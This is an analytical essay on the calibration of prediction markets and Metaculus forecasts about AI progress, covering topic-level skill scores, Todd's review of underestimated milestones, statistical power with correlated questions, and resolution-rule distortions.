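Across all topics, prices are well calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which psychologists at Tel Aviv University examined about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because they better separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

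Calibration varies by topic, which the average doesn't show. The same study found that the platforms overstated the chances of technological events and understated those of events related to elections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration on Kalshi depends on the topic, the time left and how the two combine. A good overall record therefore doesn't show that forecasts on distant AI questions are well calibrated, because those questions are a tiny part of the total.

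Prices taken just before a market resolves make the record look even better. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.025 one day before resolution. A calibrated forecaster who always answered about 97% or 3% would get that score, so most of the answers must have been nearly obvious by then. The study includes a warning against comparing this score with those of platforms that ask harder questions.

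For AI questions alone, the largest set of results comes from Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) collected resolved yes-or-no markets with at least three traders and a life of at least a week. It took each market's probability three days after opening, halfway through its life and three days before it resolved, then calculated a skill score for each topic:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)],

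where b is the fraction of the topic's markets that resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew only b and gave it as the answer every time would score 0, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill after 3 days | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
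| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

One market can have several labels, so the topics overlap. In the technical-timelines markets, a constant forecast of 37% would have given a Brier score of 0.233. Market prices scored 0.196 after three days and 0.086 near the end. AI prices thus contained some information from the start, but less than prices on US politics, and most of it arrived later. OpenAI markets scored better than AI markets in general, perhaps because many of them concern company news, which is easier to follow than research.

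Across all topics, early prices had almost no predictive skill in markets that took about a year to resolve, where people might want them most. This was true for the first few days of trading. Accuracy improved with trading volume, but most of the gain came with the first 1,000 units of play money, and above 10,000 units accuracy stopped improving or got worse.

Manifold's early prices were also about 8 percentage points too high on average, and still 6 points too high halfway through the markets. The study's method may explain part of this error. A reader objected that the study had selected markets using information that nobody had at the time of the forecast, and the author agreed and decided to withdraw the post for revision.

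This could bias the result. Suppose 100 markets with distant deadlines are correctly priced at 40%. If 8 of the 40 successful events happen between the third day and the seventh, the one-week filter drops those markets. Only 32 of the remaining 92 resolve Yes, or 35%, so accurate prices look 5 points too high. New Year's resolutions are another likely cause, since people created 6,082 markets on their resolutions and kept only 16% of them. The skill scores have the same selection flaw and are best read as rough comparisons between topics. The study gives no separate figure for whether AI prices were too high or too low.

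### The record on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money, so their results should be read separately from those of the markets. In an older analysis of its own record, Metaculus counted 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, and then moves the result further from 50%, scored 0.182.

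Metaculus published the analysis partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. Always answering 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would have earned about 0.33. A calibrated forecaster can get a poor-looking score on hard questions. If an event has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The community's score was about what a calibrated forecaster would get by answering 71% or 29% on every question.

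Comparing the community's score with 0.25 slightly overstates its advantage, though. If only a third of the events happened, as on Manifold, someone who always answered 33% would have scored 0.222, and the community's advantage over that score is small.

The record covers more than 10,000 forecasts but only 64 outcomes, so chance could also have changed the result a good deal. Metaculus simulated the 64 questions, assuming that its probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The record is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with fairly large errors.

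The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Forecasters assigned probabilities across a range of possible values. The score is the average Brier score over every yes-or-no question that such a forecast could answer, such as whether the value will be below 10 or below 20. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Chance can hardly explain the difference, but an equal spread is easy to beat if the permitted range includes many implausible values.

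Both sets of questions also covered laws, funding and company strategy, so a forecaster could score well on questions about export bans and still misjudge when a model will master a task.

### What the panels expected

Todd (2026) ran the most informative recent test of forecasts about the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. He had joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025, where experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

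| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
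| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist's forecasts were even further off. The researchers' date is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

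By his reckoning, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

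These errors may lean toward underestimates because those show up first in a count made in October. A best score can only rise, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in April but can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The timing can't explain the FrontierMath miss, however, because 94% is nearly three times 32%.

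One market price fits the same pattern. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 23% chance that a model would reach 90% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and four months later models had reached 94%. Some of the traders' doubt may have been about how the question would be resolved. Events with a 23% chance happen nearly one time in four, so this result doesn't show on its own that the price was wrong.

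### When informed people are wrong together

An error of this kind changes the average informed belief, m, and herding does not cause it. Suppose a milestone has a true chance of 60%, but informed people rely on an old trend and give it 30% on average. Under the herding formula, the odds then go to 30%, with or without proportional copiers. The price would still recover quickly from a random push, because informed traders would keep returning it to the mistaken 30%.

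If half the bettors always backed the leader, the price could end up close to the truth, at 65%, but only if a few early bets happened to put Yes ahead.

Informed people can easily make the same mistake, since they study the same graphs. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores too literally. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, people may expect it to gain two points per period and reach 10% after three more, but it will reach 32% if it keeps doubling.

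A moderate error about the speed of progress can produce a large error in a probability. Suppose informed people expect a milestone in three years, with a standard deviation of one year. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, they will put the chance of reaching it within two years at 16%. If they should have expected it in two years, with the same standard deviation, the right probability is 50%. Their forecasts for neighbouring milestones would all be too low for the same reason.

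In 2025, company leaders' forecasts came closer to the outcomes than the panels' did. But these leaders also raise money by sounding optimistic, so outsiders had good reason to discount what they said. A market would have reflected the leaders' view only if people who shared it had staked enough money to move the price.

Raising every price on an AI milestone may not be the right correction for the error, because the Tel Aviv study found that forecasts on technology were too high. The two findings can both be true, since "technology" covers much more than AI capabilities, and the study spans ten years while Todd's review covers 18 months of unusually fast progress. Forecasters also learn. Todd writes that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards, so a reader who still adjusted them upwards would probably overshoot.

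### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose a platform prices a set of milestones at 70%, and we want to know whether events at that price really happen less often. By the usual standards, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catch a real error 80% of the time. If the questions are independent, the number required is

n = [1.96 √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))]² / (0.7 − q)²,

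where q is the true frequency.

| True frequency of events priced at 70% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44 |
| 60% | About 170 |
| 65% | About 680 |

If 44 questions are priced at 70% and the price is accurate, about 31 should resolve Yes. If the true frequency is 50%, the expected number is 22, and the test would reject the price if 24 or fewer resolved Yes. Detecting an error of 10 points instead of 20 requires about four times as many questions. For unlikely milestones, telling a true 10% from a stated 5% takes about 185 questions, although a reader preparing for a dangerous capability would care a great deal about that difference.

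The questions used to test a price must also all have been forecast near that price. If the 64 Metaculus questions had been spread evenly from 0 to 100%, six or seven would have fallen in any ten-point band. Spread the same way, Manifold's 962 markets on technical timelines would put about 96 in each band. If the markets are independent, that is enough to detect a 20-point error but not a 10-point one.

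The outcomes of AI questions usually aren't independent. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics and programming in the same month, and a shortage of chips can delay every laboratory. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions count as only n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones.

| Questions | Worth at ρ = 0.02 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
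| 50 | 25 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.9 |

At an average correlation of 0.1, fifty questions give only as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above ten. Telling 50% from 70% takes 44 independent questions, which a platform could match by adding questions only if the average correlation were below about 0.023.

A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes is easy to overlook. If progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each milestone has an 85% chance when it is fast and a 55% chance when it is slow, a forecaster who doesn't know which will happen should answer 70% every time. The outcomes then have a correlation of about 0.1. Out of 50 such milestones, about 42 will happen in a fast period and about 27 in a slow one. The forecaster will look too cautious in the first case and too bold in the second, even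 though 70% was the best available forecast for each milestone.

Todd's results have the same limitation. The benchmarks, the length of tasks and the revenue all depend on how quickly models improved between 2025 and 2026, so the five misses are closer to one large miss than to five independent ones. They are good evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but much weaker evidence that forecasters habitually underestimate AI progress.

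Questions asked one after another are more useful for judging forecasters' accuracy than many questions asked at once. A forecaster who sees the first answer before making the second forecast can learn from it, so if the forecasts use all the available information, later errors should be unrelated to earlier ones. A series of monthly questions can build up a useful record fairly quickly, whereas a hundred questions that all run from 2026 to 2030 will mostly show whether AI progress was fast or slow in that period. However, a record on monthly questions is weaker evidence of how accurate forecasts are four years ahead.

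### Rules and deadlines

A correct forecast of AI progress can still score badly if the rules settle the question in an unexpected way. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes this problem in a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. The rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator. Kalshi leaves such cases to a member of staff. Thousands of markets settle each month, so a few are bound to depend on details that traders hadn't considered.

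This risk distorts extreme prices the most. Suppose any question has a 10% chance of being settled incorrectly. A milestone with a 95% chance should then trade at 86%, and one with a 5% chance at 14%. Nearly two-thirds of the 14% price comes from the risk of a wrong ruling. A reader who took 14% as the chance of the capability itself would almost triple the true chance, even though the traders had priced the contract correctly.

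Questions about AI milestones are probably resolved wrongly as No more often than as Yes, because a laboratory may reach a milestone without publishing a qualifying score before the deadline. The record then makes the crowd's forecast look too high when it may not have been.

The choice of deadline matters just as much. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This forecast would have looked badly wrong on a question about whether the score would reach 90% by the end of 2026, but excellent if the deadline had been the end of 2030.

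Long deadlines also distort the early results. If 100 milestones have a deadline at the end of 2030 and are all correctly priced at 30%, perhaps ten will have happened by the end of 2026. Those ten markets will have resolved Yes, while the other 90 will still be open because they can't resolve No before the deadline. Someone who counted only the resolved markets would find that events priced at 30% had happened every time. Counting all 100 in 2031 would give the correct 30%.
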